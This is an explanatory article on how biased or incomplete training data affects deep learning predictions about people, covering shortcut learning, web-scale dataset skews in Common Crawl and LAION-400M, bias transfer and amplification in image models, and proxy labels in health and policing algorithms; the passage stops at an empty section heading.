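# Bias and gaps in deep learning training data, and their effect on predictions about people

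## What makes a training dataset biased or incomplete?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers collect many inputs, such as photographs, loan applications or hospital records, and attach an answer, called a label, to each. This collection is the training dataset, or a corpus if it is a very large body of text or images. The engineers then run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs come close to the labels.

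Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use deep learning models, along with simpler statistical ones, to predict whether someone will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or commit another offence. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a predictive system as usually having two parts: a model that turns a person's records into a prediction, and a decision rule that turns the prediction into an action. The simplest decision rule applies the same cut-off to everyone.

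A deep learning system's predictions are based almost entirely on its training examples. A dataset is incomplete if it lacks people, situations or facts that will come up when the system is used. It is harder to say whether a dataset is biased, partly because people use the word in two different senses.

### Fitting a model by its average error

Training begins with a function whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set more or less at random. The training procedure runs the function on some examples, compares each output with the label, and measures the mismatch with a number called the loss, which is smaller for better answers. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times. Large language models are trained the same way on text, with the next fragment of text as the label.

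Training aims to find, among all the functions the model could become, the one with the smallest average loss over the training examples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives this standard definition, known as empirical risk minimisation.

A model's training loss does not depend on why a pattern holds. Suppose a bank's loan officers spent years turning down applicants from one district, and the label is the officer's decision. The applicant's district then helps to predict the label, so a model that uses it has a lower average loss than one that ignores it, and training will favour using it. Training favours patterns the bank wants the model to learn, such as the link between missed payments and default, for the same reason. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) state in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*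 that models reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive. A model therefore cannot learn an injustice that left no trace in the records, or only traces that don't help to predict the label.

### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is a systematic departure from a target, such as a bathroom scale always reading two kilos too heavy, rather than random variation around the right value. In the social sense, bias is an unjustified disadvantage to a group of people. Mitchell and colleagues divide complaints about "biased data" along this line. They use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, whether from unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement, and "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that the data record.

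A dataset can be statistically biased without being socially biased. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, describe a model that learned from badly calibrated sensors to predict when factory machines will need maintenance. Its predictions will be inaccurate, but they will not disadvantage any group of people. Mitchell and colleagues imagine the reverse case, a perfect measurement of crime. The data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect the society that produces them, including its choices about what to define as a crime.

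Emory and Grossman also write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which the perfect crime record appears to contradict. The disagreement is probably about what the data should be measured against. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the world as it is with the world as it should be. A perfect record has no bias when measured against the world as it is, but it may have plenty when measured against the world as it should be, and social bias is then a kind of systematic departure from that standard. Using the second standard requires someone to decide how the world should be, which can't be determined from a dataset.

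Baumann makes this dependence explicit by contrasting two positions from earlier work on fairness. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements capture people's real qualities well enough, and differences between groups are legitimate grounds for different decisions. Under "we are all equal", a measured difference between groups is evidence that the measurement is distorted. People who hold different positions can therefore disagree about whether a dataset is biased even if they agree on every number in it.

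Whether a dataset is biased also depends on how the model will be used. *Bias in Machine Learning* observes that a model that predicts which loans a bank will grant should reflect the bank's prejudices, while a model that advises the bank on whom to lend to should not. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias as the breaking of an expected symmetry. They likewise distinguish inaccuracy from unfair treatment and judge each in its context.

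### Four faults in data about people

Baumann notes that there is little agreement on how to classify faults in training data. But most lists include some version of four faults, which are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs.

A coverage gap exists when people, places, languages or situations are rarer in the data than where the system is used, or missing from the data altogether. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* gives the example of a symptom-checking app whose makers gathered all their data through smartphones and online interaction, and so gathered little about elderly people without access to either. The few members of a group who do appear in a dataset may be typical of the group, or they may be a skewed selection, such as only those with low incomes. In Baumann's account, a skewed selection can create a disparity, while thin but typical coverage cannot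 create one by itself but can make an existing one worse.

Labels can also be wrong. Models that assess people awaiting trial usually learn from records of re-arrest, because no record of actual offending exists. Re-arrest is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate how often that group offends. A related problem is selective labels, where outcomes exist only for people who received a particular earlier decision, such as loan applicants who were approved.

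A dataset can also be biased because it accurately records an unequal past. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) cites estimates that put the pay gap between men and women at 17% to 21%. A payroll database can show that gap even when every salary in it is correct, and a model that uses the database to propose starting salaries would tend to carry the gap forward. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) stresses that a model can reinforce such inequalities by reproducing them accurately. Better sampling does not fix this, because the inequality is in the salaries themselves.

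The last fault is having too little information about the people in the dataset. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American credit scores using credit reports on 50 million consumers. They measured how well a score at the time of a mortgage application separated people who later defaulted from people who did not, and found the scores 7% to 9% less predictive for minority or low-income applicants. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or few years of history, accounted for roughly half of this gap. To test whether the scores were less predictive because the model was fitted mostly to other people, they trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving the groups different weights in training. Neither did much to close the gap.

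That result illustrates the difference between missing information and a coverage gap. Adding more applicants with thin files would add rows to the table, but the lender needs more columns, meaning more information about each applicant. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in mortgage approval by up to half. This figure comes from an economic model of lenders' decisions, not an observed change, so it deserves more caution than the gap in predictive power. Even with full files, the best possible predictor would still make some error, which statisticians call irreducible error.

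The four faults overlap in real data, and Baumann warns that different causes can produce very similar patterns. For example, a lower recorded repayment rate in one neighbourhood might come from unrecorded repayments, real hardship, or an unrepresentative selection of borrowers.

### Shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a dataset with correct labels and broad coverage. It may learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the shapes swapped positions, its performance fell to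 random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

This is unsurprising, because training minimises average error, and location and shape reduced it equally well on those pictures. Nothing in the examples marked shape as the intended cue. The usual check, testing the model on held-back examples, does not reveal the problem because those examples contain the same cue. Revealing it requires examples from a different source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

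In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models read short summaries of the facts, taken from judgments the tribunal wrote after deciding the cases. The summaries were supposed to leave out the result, but wording such as "respondents failed to" revealed it. A model restricted to 200 suspicious three-word phrases, 4% of its usual vocabulary, still predicted outcomes better than doctoral students of employment law who read the same summaries.

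Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers deleted those phrases before training. The phrases were enough for good scores, but the model didn't need them because the summaries held other useful information. It is less clear how much of that information was legitimate. A language model had listed the suspicious phrases, and it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time on a sample of 30, so other revealing phrases may well have survived the deletion.

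Models can also use group membership as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) refers to Alzheimer's classifiers that exploited traces of patients' sex and race in brain scans, even where a person could not see them. If such a trace correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, a model may rely on it and do worse for patients who do not fit the correlation.

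### Group error rates and the choice of shares

A model can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one group. Group error rates, computed separately for each group of people, show these differences. They include false positives (predicting that someone will default when they would have repaid) and false negatives (predicting that someone will repay when they go on to default). Using a set of intensive-care records, Gourabathina and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way, to minimize average error, was right 80.0% of the time overall but 72.1% of the time for the worst-served group, defined by race and gender together. On a registry of heart patients, with groups defined by age and gender, the gap was much smaller, at 95.1% overall and 93.3% for the worst-served group.

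The average error is each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the data, summed over the groups. A made-up example shows how much depends on the shares. Suppose training has only two rules to choose between, and two groups to serve:

| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average if 90% of the data are from A | Average if two thirds are from A | Average if half are from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
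| Rule 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| Rule 2 | 15% | 10% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 12.5% |

Rule 1 has an error rate of 5% for group A and 30% for group B, while rule 2 has an error rate of 15% for A and 10% for B. Training selects the rule with the lower average error, which is rule 1 when 90% of the data comes from A and rule 2 when the groups have equal shares. The selected rule changes even though no labels have been corrected and no new information about anyone has been added. If s is B's share of the data, the average error rates in percent are 5 + 25s for rule 1 and 15 − 5s for rule 2, which are equal when s is one third. Training therefore selects rule 1 when B's share is below one third and rule 2 when it is above.

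No set of shares is neutral. Shares that match the population count every person once, but they leave members of B six times as likely as members of A to get a wrong answer. Equal shares lead to more mistakes overall. Among 1,000 people of whom 900 belong to A, rule 1 makes 75 mistakes and rule 2 makes 145, with 20 fewer in B and 90 more in A. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) treats this as an open choice of weights. If 90% of the population belongs to one group, a designer may give that group's error a weight of 0.9, or may choose 0.5 to keep the smaller group from being overshadowed, and either choice is a judgment about how much errors in each group matter.

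Using rule 1 for A and rule 2 for B would avoid the trade-off, with error rates of 5% and 10%. In American lending, however, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids decisions based on race or sex, and Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. A third rule that served both groups well would also remove the trade-off, which arises only when one model must serve groups that differ in ways that matter for the prediction.

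Real training also differs from the example because the model has to learn each group's pattern from the data instead of starting with fixed rules. A group's share of the data therefore affects how well the model can fit that group's pattern, as well as how much the group's errors count. In the mathematical setting of *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a shrinking minority share pulls the fitted model towards the majority's pattern. In contrast to the table above, *Representation Matters* (2021) finds that extra examples help most where there are few, and that if the groups are equally hard to learn, the dataset that gives the lowest error over the whole population includes more of the minority than its population share. Up to a point, then, collecting more data from a small group can reduce overall error.

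Reweighting existing data can increase errors for some groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examined a common method that weights examples so that group membership and outcome become statistically unrelated. The method raised the false negative rate in the group where the outcome was more common, and raised it most when that group was a minority.

All this shows what faulty data can do in principle, but measurement is needed to find out what it does to trained models and the people they assess. A model that accurately predicts people's judgments or outcomes may still not explain them, because it can score well by relying on a shortcut. And if the choice of proportions in a dataset is never neutral and some faults lie outside the dataset, better data may not be a cure.

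## How do web-scale datasets represent people, and what do models learn from them?

Many of the largest training datasets come from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages that a foundation of the same name has collected at regular intervals since 2008. People rarely appear in it if they put little text and few pictures online, or if few websites use their language. The data therefore has gaps in coverage before a developer makes any choices about it.

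### Languages on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.9% of pages in the August 2026 scan were only in English, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. The English-only share had fallen only slightly from 39.0% in January 2019. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English at 42% of Common Crawl pages and 18% of the world's speakers. The two sets of figures are compatible, since some of the mixed pages would count as English if each page were assigned only one language.

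Other counts differ by much more. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it knew. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) put English at 22% of pages in a sample of the million most visited sites, using a method designed to account for multilingual sites. A company site with an English version and nine translations might count as one English site or as one-tenth English, depending on the method. OBDILCI argues that earlier methods favoured English, and it had predicted a low figure. Even its 22% is a little above English's share of speakers. The Common Crawl figures matter more for training data, though, because developers use that archive.

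English becomes more dominant in the datasets that developers build and share. Wilson and colleagues studied the datasets on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models and data. English alone made up 57% of language-tagged text by volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%. The tags covered 7,934 languages, but 96% of them appeared only in multilingual datasets, usually in just a few. These figures are rough because uploaders supply most of the tags. Filters that developers apply before training can also remove more of some people's text than of others'. In December 2024, Common Crawl began a Web Languages Project to address the overrepresentation of English and asked speakers of other languages to help.

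### Where the pictures come from

Image datasets have a similar skew by country. Research on older collections, such as ImageNet and OpenImages, found too many pictures from North America and Europe. Shankar and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017, as did DeVries and colleagues in 2019, when the standard image collections were far smaller than today's.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) measured the geographical skew in three much larger datasets of images with English captions. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, roads, beaches and wedding dresses, and took up to a million captions mentioning each one. A language model picked out any place name, looked it up in a geographical database and chose the most likely country, which helps with names like Cambridge that occur in more than one country. A second model then discarded images that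 did not show the thing mentioned.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images whose captions named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In the largest dataset, Re-LAION, a country's number of images correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match), but only weakly with its population (0.26) and number of internet users (0.34). South America's share was much higher among Spanish captions, at 26.4%, so a developer who collects only English captions misses many of the available images of South America.

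More than half of the captions named no place, including over 80% of those about kitchens and living rooms. The percentages describe only the captions that did, and nobody knows whether the other images have the same geographic distribution. They may not, since people may be more likely to name a place when it is far from home.

More images from a country do not always mean more variety. Basu and colleagues scored the variety of each country's images and found that it correlated only moderately (0.54) with the number of images. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's images showed mountains, bridges and scenic views.

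They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.3, a text-to-image model trained on the English part of LAION, the project behind Re-LAION. For each pairing of a thing and a country, they made 250 images with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". Most of the images looked reasonably realistic, but together they showed almost none of the variety in the real photographs. The generated Indian cars tended to look old and dilapidated, while the real photographs from India showed all sorts of cars.

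### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every visible person in one of the standard web datasets to study how it depicts people. Counting countries or languages gives little information about this. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million images and their accompanying web text, found through Common Crawl. LAION distributes only web addresses, so some images become unavailable over time. The researchers used the 376 million image-text pairs they had recovered by September 2022, about nine-tenths of the original.

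An object detector drew boxes around 276.8 million people. The researchers set it to accept uncertain detections because they preferred a few false boxes to missed people. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had someone missing. They then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

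To label perceived gender, the researchers ran three models that can interpret images on a sample of three million boxes. Each model labelled each box "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used most of these to train a smaller classifier that labelled the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-back examples. This figure overstates its accuracy, since the correct labels were taken from the same three models, mostly on images they had labelled identically. On two datasets that other researchers had labelled, the classifier scored 95% and 90%.

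Perceived race was harder to classify. The researchers used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the captions for countries and terms related to each category, had the same three models label a million images per category, and kept only the images where all three labels matched the search term's category. The classifier trained on these images matched 87.4% of the held-back labels.

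Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. The researchers compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between the people and the classifier. If two annotators would agree on 20% of images by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.65 means they agree on 72%. The people disagreed most about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

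The classifier's labels therefore match people's labels about as well as people's labels match each other, and a better classifier could not improve much on this because there is no settled answer. The labels record how someone looks to an observer, which may differ from how that person identifies. This is arguably the right thing to measure in a study of stereotypes, but it would be wrong to use it for almost any decision about an individual.

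### Who appears, and next to which words

About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% contained women. The classifier labelled the people in around 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label, so more than half of the people with a clear label were labelled White.

Girrbach and colleagues next looked for images with captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels. An increase of 100% means that a group's share of the crime-related images was twice its share of the dataset.

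| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, and the groups differ greatly in size. A group that made up 2% of all images would make up about 6% of the crime-word images after a 206% rise. The White group is much larger, so it could still account for most of the people in those images after a 22% fall.

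A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person in the picture committed a crime. The person might be a victim, a police officer, a lawyer or an actor in a thriller. But a model that learns to match whole captions to whole images gets no separate label for who did what, so it could still learn to associate the people pictured with crime.

The race labels may have contributed to the figure for Middle Eastern people. The researchers found the classifier's training examples for that category by searching captions for related terms. If many of those captions came from war reporting, the classifier might have learned to treat the look of a news photograph as a sign of being Middle Eastern. The comparison with human annotators makes a very large error of this kind unlikely. The overall patterns also held when the researchers kept only the classifier's more confident race labels.

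The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored each caption as positive or negative and set aside the neutral ones. A third of the remaining captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%.

The researchers also looked for themes in descriptions that a model had written of each person. Men labelled Middle Eastern were unusually likely to appear with weapons and the military, while people labelled White appeared with general subjects such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. These descriptions may reflect the model's own associations as well as the contents of the images. The crime-word and tone results don't have this problem, because they rely on the original captions.

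### From the dataset to the model

With labels for a whole dataset, researchers can measure bias transfer, the extent to which an association in the training data reappears in the trained model. Girrbach and colleagues did this for gender, using more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Each word had to appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

They first measured the association between words and gender in the data. For each word, they took the images that showed only men or only women and had the word in their captions. The dataset's score for the word was the share of these images that showed women.

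The first models they tested were versions of CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and learns to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each word, the researchers calculated

score = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

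A positive score means the model places the word closer to images of women. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, makes the scores for different words comparable.

The researchers then plotted the model's score against the dataset's score for every word and fitted a straight line. For a published list of 2,261 words, the dataset's gender ratios accounted for 71% of the variation in the model's scores (R² = 0.71) when the images of men and women came from LAION-400M, and for 64% and 57% with images from two other sources. The fit was weaker for a second, shorter list with more general words, such as adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

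The researchers tested Stable Diffusion more directly by prompting two versions with "a picture of a" followed by each word. They collected 100 images showing one clearly male or female person where they could, and calculated the share of women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

These relationships are strong for such a simple measure, which records only whether a caption contains a particular word. But R² measures how closely the model follows the data, not whether the two are equally biased. If a generator doubled every imbalance in its data, an occupation with 45% women would come out at 40% and one with 40% would come out at 30%, but the points would still lie exactly on a straight line and R² would be 1.

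A correlation also cannot show that the data caused the model's bias. The researchers tested versions of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that they expected to be similar to LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data are not public, and some of the gender associations may come from those data. The model that classified the gender of the generated people was also one of the three that had supplied labels for the dataset's gender classifier. If it tends to misclassify certain people in both the dataset and the generated images, those shared errors would raise the correlation.

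The direct test would be to change the gender ratios in the dataset, train a new model from scratch and see whether its associations change to match. Girrbach and colleagues leave this to future work. Their straight line also cannot show developers which images to add to reach a chosen output, a problem that is still unsolved.

They suggest several explanations for the 30% to 40% of the variation that the line leaves unexplained. A word may pick up an association indirectly. If "toolbox" often appears with "mechanic", and "mechanic" with men, then "toolbox" may become associated with men even in captions that mention no one. The training method may also matter, and the relationship may not be a straight line, although fitting a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remainder is probably measurement error, because the labels are imperfect.

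The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not labelled White, a coverage gap that is itself a reason to study race. The result is therefore not evidence that racial associations fail to transfer.

### Does a model exaggerate its data?

In 2017 Zhao and colleagues reported that models can exaggerate the associations in their training data, which is now called bias amplification. Their models labelled several things in an image at once, including a person's gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, adapt the 2017 approach to measure how much further a model's output is from an even split than its data:

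amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

T is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation, and G is the percentage in the model's output. If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of the generated engineers are, the training images are 25 percentage points from an even split and the output is 40, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

This is puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when it happens, using an artificial problem in which they could control the bias exactly. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects and randomly divided the types of object into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted and normal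 pictures stood in for two groups of people. In one version, they inverted 20% of the pictures in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class.

A model could exaggerate the association in its training data. The two classes were the same size, so 80% of the inverted pictures were negative. A model that could detect inversion but not identify the object would be most accurate by labelling every inverted picture "negative", which would raise the association from 80% to 100%. A model that recognised every object perfectly would reproduce the 80%.

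The experiments fit this explanation. Models amplified the bias most strongly early in training, when they had learned to detect inversion but not yet to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks, so that models had to predict inversion and the object defined the group, the models initially understated the bias. In another test, the researchers blended a picture that indicated the group with a picture that indicated the class. Models understated the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture.

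The smallest and largest models amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models depend on the easiest cue, while large ones can learn both cues and use the group to make their answers more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, probably because they hadn't learned the association properly.

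If the same mechanism operates in photographs of people, amplification should be most common where gender or race is easier to see than what the model is meant to predict. That seems plausible for many occupations, but Hall and colleagues tested only two classes and two artificial groups. It may also be hard to check in practice, because measuring how easily a model can recognise a group may require building a model that recognises it, which developers may have good reasons to avoid.

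An image generator doesn't have to choose the most likely answer, so the arithmetic above may not apply to it. Seshadri and colleagues still found what looked like strong amplification in Stable Diffusion. They compared training images for 62 occupations with 500 generated images for each occupation and each of four short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images.

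The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, and captions were more likely to mention it when it was unusual for the job. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women appeared in 25% of all the training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. Of the engineers the model generated, 10% were women, so it did not exaggerate the imbalance in the training images whose captions were most like its prompts.

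Some words also had different meanings in the two places. A caption with "president" might refer to the head of a local business association, while the model took the same word in a short prompt to mean a national leader, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison several times, each time making the captions and prompts more alike:

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
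|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't mention gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should. When a caption specifies a woman, the model nearly always draws a woman, so there is little room for error. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate. This is small, but Seshadri and colleagues could rule out chance. They left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output, so the averages don't cover them.

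Whether Stable Diffusion amplifies bias therefore depends on what its output is compared with. Whatever the explanation, someone who types a short prompt for an engineer will see 10% women, although women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images. The explanation matters to developers because, if the model is accurately reproducing what it learned from captions that leave gender out, rewriting captions to resemble real prompts may help more than changing how the model learns. Seshadri and colleagues suggest trying this.

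The finding is also relevant to the other studies of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues counted captions that stated a person's gender but used prompts that didn't, so the same mismatch may account for some of the variation that their linear fit didn't explain. Basu and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing their generated images only with photographs that had short captions, but they still suspected that plain prompts produce close-ups, which would make the output look less varied.

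*Bias amplification* can also refer to the effect of training one model on two groups together instead of training a separate model for each. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) measures this by dividing the disparity between the groups under the shared model by the disparity under the separate models. A model could amplify bias in this sense while reproducing every ratio in its data exactly, so two studies that use different definitions can reach opposite conclusions about amplification even if they agree on the facts.

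### The same path in language models

Researchers have also begun to study how bias passes from text corpora to finished models. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Common Crawl text similar to the image audit. Its software finds mentions of demographic groups, then classifies the language about each group as favourable or unfavourable. This goes beyond counting which words appear near each other, but the classifier may have biases of its own.

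After training a language model on its original corpus, developers shape its behavior through post-training, which uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. The model might learn an association at either stage, and a test of the finished model can't show which.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines the stages of training separately using OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The study tests four copies, one from before post-training and one from after each of its three stages, which train the model on example responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and tasks with automatically checkable answers. It examines which gender each copy gives to a person in a given occupation when it writes a story. The study also counts how often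 the example responses present people in 15 occupations as male or female, and most of the occupations are predominantly male. If the genders in the model's stories move towards those ratios after it trains on the examples, that would be better evidence of transfer than a single correlation, because the comparison is between two versions of the same model.

Test results may also depend on when within a training stage a model is tested. Hall and colleagues saw bias amplification rise and fall during training, and earlier research cited in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that gender biases fluctuated unexpectedly during the initial training of some language models. A single measurement may therefore show unusually high or low bias for that model.

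Language models now write part of the web from which later models learn. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 scan contained text that AI had written or edited, after correcting for errors in AI-detection software. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages without English. It was lowest (11.6%) on sites at the centre of the web's network of links and highest (27.5%) on sites at the edges, which are mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. An association that one model learns could therefore enter the training data of the next. The study did not examine how the AI text portrays people, so it does not show whether that text strengthens or dilutes existing associations.

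## What goes wrong when labels come from decisions and official records?

Even if a dataset includes everyone a system will assess, it can teach a model the wrong thing, because its labels may not measure what matters. Health systems record what they spend on patients, not how much care the patients need. Police forces record arrests but miss most offences that don't lead to one. A model can predict such labels very accurately and, as with shortcuts, testing it on held-back records won't reveal the problem.

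### Health spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to score patients and find those who need the places most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms, which affected millions of patients.

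The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs. Costs are an attractive label because health systems already record them and sick people tend to cost more. But costs also depend on how easily people can get care, and White patients tended to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who sees doctors less often, costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first person well above the second, who would have to become sicker to get the same score.

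The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the scores measured need, the two groups would have been about equally sick. The researchers needed separate data on patients' health to make this comparison, because checking predicted costs against actual costs would only have tested how well the algorithm predicted the proxy.

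Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received the help, and removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. The higher figure is for a selection in which patients with equal scores are equally sick, and a model retrained on a new label might not reach it.

Changing the label does help, though. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) credit the original study with showing that replacing spending with a more direct measure of need improves both accuracy and equity. The two goals did not conflict, because the patients whom the cost label ranked too low were the ones the programme was meant to help. Adding more Black patients to the data, still labelled by cost, would only have led the model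 to learn the same spending gap more precisely.

The replacement label needs the same scrutiny, because a count of diagnosed illnesses will still miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Choosing a label well means starting from the purpose of the decision, identifying the recorded quantity closest to it, and then finding out who is likely to have a misleading record.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

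Sometimes a developer has only the proxy to train on. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving the model every available input can then backfire, although this is the usual advice because training should ignore the useless ones. They used the public version of the health data, which is synthetic but approximates the original, to train two models to predict costs. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had 128, all about current health.

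They then compared how well the models found patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helped predict future spending but did not help find these patients.

The same thing can happen with arrests. Suppose two men have two past arrests each. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first man's district and one in ten in the second's, so we would estimate about 10 past offences for the first man and 20 for the second. If both then move closer to an average of 15, they might commit 12 and 18 offences the next year. The first man can expect 2.4 arrests (12 ÷ 5) and the second 1.8 (18 ÷ 10). A model that takes district into account will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who reads that prediction as a forecast of crime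 will wrongly conclude that he will commit more offences than the second man.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true quantity, or the reverse. Their proof of this version of the rule assumes that the model's prediction changes in a straight line with the input.

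The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how the input relates to something nobody recorded. The researchers tried it on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but had to simulate the actual offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worsened predictions if they assumed those people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. Arrest records cannot show which assumption is right, but other evidence occasionally can. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

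### Patrols that produce their own data

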